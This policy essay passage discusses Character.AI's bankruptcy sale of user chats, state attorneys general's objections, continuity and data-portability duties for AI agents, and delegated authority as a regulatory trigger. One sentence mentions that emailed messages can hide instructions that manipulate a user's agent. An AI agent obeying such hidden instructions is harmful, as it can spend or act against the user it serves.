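If a company told customers it wouldn't transfer their personal information, American bankruptcy law requires a privacy ombudsman's review and the court's approval for a sale that departs from that policy. Character.AI argued that its policy already permitted the transfer, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The states quoted a line from the same policy: "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." At first the judge only encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman. The court later ordered one, according to a statement by North Carolina's attorney general in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale*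 (2026).

The states had also asked for nine conditions on user data, but the company's draft contract left out all of them (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*). On 16 November the company signed a $10 million opening deal with Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company three days old. Rijo (2026) describes the terms in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*. The deal required the court to let the chats move without further consent and to clear the buyer of liability for earlier conversations. Character.AI's own assurances about privacy and age checks would expire when the sale closed.

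Forty-two attorneys general objected. They said that the buyer wouldn't have to follow the old privacy policy or honour requests to delete data.

Smirks and Pangs won the auction in December with a bid of over $32 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). About $24.7 million of that was cash, The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports. Adults' accounts, characters and chat histories will move to the buyer so they can continue without interruption, but under-18s' accounts won't move. The company says the buyer is committed to high privacy standards, but its announcement gives users no way to enforce them. The court will consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

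Keeping the service running is good for someone who would grieve for a lost character, as many Chinese users did. It is much worse for someone who told a therapist character about childhood abuse, forgot the account, and doesn't know the company that now holds the transcript. A single rule for every account will fail one of them, so the court could instead require the company to ask each user whether to move, export or delete their records, and to lock the records of anyone who doesn't answer.

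### Continuity for an agent

An agent company's bankruptcy could be worse, because its records may include passwords and standing permission to act for its users. Whoever bought the tuner's provider could be able to write to his customers in his name. That permission should end on the day of the sale unless he renews it, but he should still be able to collect his records.

He would also need notice before the service shut down, because his calendar may hold forty tunings whose addresses are stored nowhere else. A bankrupt company may be unable to fund the service through a notice period, so a duty of notice would work better if operators had to set aside the cost of, say, 90 days' service in advance. An operator could owe these duties to anyone whose information it had kept in the agent's memory for six months, or on whose behalf it had authority to act.

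Calendars and letters fit standard formats, but what the agent has inferred is harder to export. Much of its value lies in these inferences, such as which customers pay late and which piano always needs a second visit. The EU's right to data portability covers information that a person provided to a company. Regulators' guidance excludes what the company inferred from it, which may take the longest to rebuild.

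Verì (2026), in *Relic and Gumi*, describes a memory design that could make this easier. Relic is a set of controls for an agent called Gumi. It stores memories as separate entries based on words the user has confirmed. Each entry can have an expiry date and limits on when Gumi may bring it up, and the system accepts sending no message as a valid outcome of a scheduled check-in. These entries should be easier to inspect, correct and move than a long summary the user never sees. But Verì hasn't verified that deletion works throughout the system, and only two people, including Verì, tried Gumi, for about a month. Gumi is also a companion, and an agent that pays bills would have to remember many things that nobody thought to confirm.

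### Does capability matter again?

For companions, a more powerful model isn't clearly more dangerous, since warmth can attach people to a fairly weak one. For agents, capability affects how much authority people hand over, and therefore what misplaced trust can cost. A rough estimate of a user's yearly loss from mistakes is

loss = unchecked decisions × error rate × cost per error

Suppose the tuner's first agent makes 2,000 decisions a year, gets 1% of them wrong, and can spend up to $100 at a time. He checks half of the decisions and catches every mistake among them. The other 1,000 decisions contain 10 mistakes, so if each costs the full $100, he loses $1,000 a year.

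A better model then cuts the error rate to 0.2%, so he stops checking and raises the limit to $2,000. His worst-case loss is now 2,000 × 0.002 × $2,000 = $8,000, eight times what it was, even though the agent makes a fifth as many mistakes per decision. These figures are invented, and most mistakes would cost less than the limit. He would also save time, which might well be worth the risk. But a more reliable agent doesn't automatically make the user safer if he responds by giving it more power.

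Anyone who can email the tuner can also try to manipulate his agent by hiding instructions in the message. American rules limit customers' losses from unauthorized electronic payments, but a payment usually doesn't count as unauthorized if the customer gave whoever made it access to the account. It is unsettled how this exception applies to AI agents.

Training compute is still not a good trigger. The tuner's exposure rose partly because he changed a spending limit, which added no training compute. The tests in frontier laws concern mass casualties and major cyberattacks, so they wouldn't apply to a van policy that costs too much either.

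Delegated authority would be a better trigger. An operator could owe the user loyalty, a readable log and disclosure of commissions once its agent can spend more than a set amount without approval, sign agreements, or send messages in the user's name. The operator knows which of these powers the agent has as soon as the user grants them, and an inspector can check them without reading anyone's conversations. But companies could avoid the trigger by asking users to approve every payment, and approving forty payments a day hardly protects a user. The trigger would also miss a person who asks an assistant what to do with her savings and then makes the transfer herself.
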